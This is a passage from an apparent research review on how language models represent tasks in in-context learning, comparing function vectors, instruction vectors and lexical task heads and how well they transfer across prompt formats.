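| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 11% | 83% | 79% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 77% | 82% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 85% | 4 |

The two kinds of prompt work about equally well, but they mostly involve different attention heads. The overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

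Some of the difference may come from the method. Prompts with shuffled labels still show what type of answer to give, so heads that supply this information score low in the demonstration ranking. Unrelated Wikipedia text doesn't show this, so the same heads can score high in the instruction ranking. Ranking both kinds of head against equally uninformative prompts would show how much of the difference remains.

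Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models, as one would expect if the vectors carried different information. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers seem to have inserted the vectors at a poor layer. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

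Unlike demonstration vectors, instruction vectors also depend on post-training. In the OLMo 2 family, which includes a model from each stage of post-training, demonstration vectors worked in every version. Instruction vectors improved after training on examples of good answers, and again after training on people's preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues think post-training creates a second mechanism for inferring tasks. But when they inserted vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models, the vectors worked well in several of them, so the later layers of those base models could already use vectors that the models were bad at forming from instructions.

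### Heads whose outputs name the task

More recently, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), including Todd, found attention heads that do seem to work across both kinds of prompt. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they applied the logit lens to individual heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and looked for outputs that decode to a description of the task. For antonyms, some heads decoded to "opposite" and "reverse". One head decoded to "cities" when the task was to name capital cities, and to "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

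On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The criterion was loose, because a head needed only one matching word among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of the prompts. A head could also copy a word such as "city" from an instruction that contains it. But a prompt such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" doesn't contain that word, so the model must have inferred the description from the pairs.

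The researchers also tested whether the heads affect the answer. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled up the averages and patched them into zero-shot prompts. Averages from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't make the model name capitals. The patched averages recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

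This result qualifies Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that the representations behind the answers are mostly tied to format. For at least some tasks, a representation shared by instructions and demonstrations can produce most of the right answers. But the evidence still comes from inserting the representation at increased strength, and Yang and colleagues tested fewer kinds of format, since their main comparison doesn't include multiple choice. Checking whether any of these heads are also concept-vector heads would show how closely the two findings are related.

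The lexical heads may also explain why wording matters so much. Accuracy on the same antonym questions could differ by a factor of four between prompts. Successful prompts activated more of the shared heads, and did so more strongly, than unsuccessful ones. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones corrected some answers.

Ambiguous demonstrations can also strengthen the wrong task. One prompt paired products with their makers and included "Hwasong-6: North Korea". Hwasong-6 is a missile, so "North Korea" could be its maker or its country. The model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, instead of the intended "Dodge". Similar prompts weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries.

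Some of the variation that Chollet attributes to slightly different programs may therefore come from differences in how strongly the model represents the same task. The two explanations could be hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone.

### Why function vectors seemed portable in 2023

Todd and colleagues' vectors kept most of their effect in new templates and also worked in ordinary sentences. This is consistent with the later results, because in all of Todd and colleagues' prompts the model had to continue the text with a word or phrase. Replacing "Q:" and "A:" with "x:" and "f(x):" alters a prompt much less than giving the model four options to choose from.

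Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested changes of wording more thoroughly, with eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models. For antonyms, they included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The vectors were the difference between the model's average state with demonstrations and its average state without them, in the same wording. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

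| Task | Tested in the same wording | Tested in other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Capital cities | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most of the effect survived, and it made no difference whether the two wordings were similar in style. The design helped in two ways. Every wording names the task, so a vector inserted after "The opposite of X is" only has to strengthen a request already in the prompt. Subtracting the state without demonstrations also removes much of what the wording contributes, whereas Todd and colleagues' method leaves it in.

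Nadaf also found that the cosine between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in the other's wording. After accounting for the task, the cosine explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the type of prompt they came from, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Vectors at nearly right angles can therefore have similar effects, so Opiełka and colleagues' steering results are better evidence of format dependence than their cosines are.

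The whole internal state seems to transfer better than the output of a few selected heads. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) extracted task vectors using Hendel and colleagues' method in models that accept both text and images. They took a vector from written examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and patched it in while the model processed an image that stood for a country. With the vector, Idefics2 averaged 51% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 1% without it and 18% when the written examples were in the prompt. Vectors from instructions worked about as well as those from five examples, and the average of the two worked better than either.

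That is a bigger change than a new template, and the task still transferred. The whole state at a middle layer includes the outputs of function-vector heads, lexical task heads and any concept-vector heads from earlier layers. When researchers keep only the heads that contribute most to the answer in one setting, they may discard the part of the representation that transfers best to other settings. However, Luo and colleagues' questions were all open-ended too, so their result doesn't show that a whole state would transfer to multiple choice.

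### What each reading can take from this

Function vectors fit the stored-program reading fairly well. A vector that contains "opposite", "in French" and "as a single word" works better as a key to a specific routine than as a symbol for an abstract relation. Chollet could also say that choosing an opposite from a list is a different program from producing one. But shared representations exist and affect some answers, which is harder for this reading to explain. If a model used only an address for each kind of prompt, there would be no obvious reason for it to have a head that represents "opposite" in the same way in English, French and multiple choice, unless the programs themselves were organised by concept.

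The general-computation reading requires format-independent symbols. Concept vectors come close to this, but no one has shown that they contribute much to ordinary in-context learning. Lexical task heads contribute more, though on some tasks they account for only a tenth of the performance.

The shared representations may also be limited to familiar concepts. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for a common representation of "next" and "previous" in two kinds of task. One asked for the next or previous item in a known list, such as Tuesday after Monday. The other asked for the item before or after an asterisk in a row of letters or words. The best head scored 0.16 on representational similarity, compared with 0.75 for concepts such as antonyms. Llama 3.1 70B was still 98% accurate on the known lists and 62% accurate on the rows, so it could do both without an apparent common vector.

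That could mean the model has a separate routine for each, or that the tasks have less in common than their names suggest, since one requires knowing the order of the days and the other requires finding an asterisk. In a more telling test, the researchers showed the model an alphabet and asked it to continue a pattern such as "abc" to "abd". Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and zero with ten. A model with a usable concept of "next" should have been able to follow the new order given in the prompt.

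Ye and colleagues' function-induction heads are the best counterexample, because the same six heads added one to sums and shifted exam answers forward by one letter. Nobody has extracted a vector from these heads in one format and tested whether it works in the other. All seven concepts in the 2026 study have common names, and lexical task heads can be found only for tasks that a few words describe. Repeating the comparison with an unfamiliar rule, posed both as an open-ended question and as multiple choice, would show whether a model can form a format-independent representation of a rule it has just worked out.
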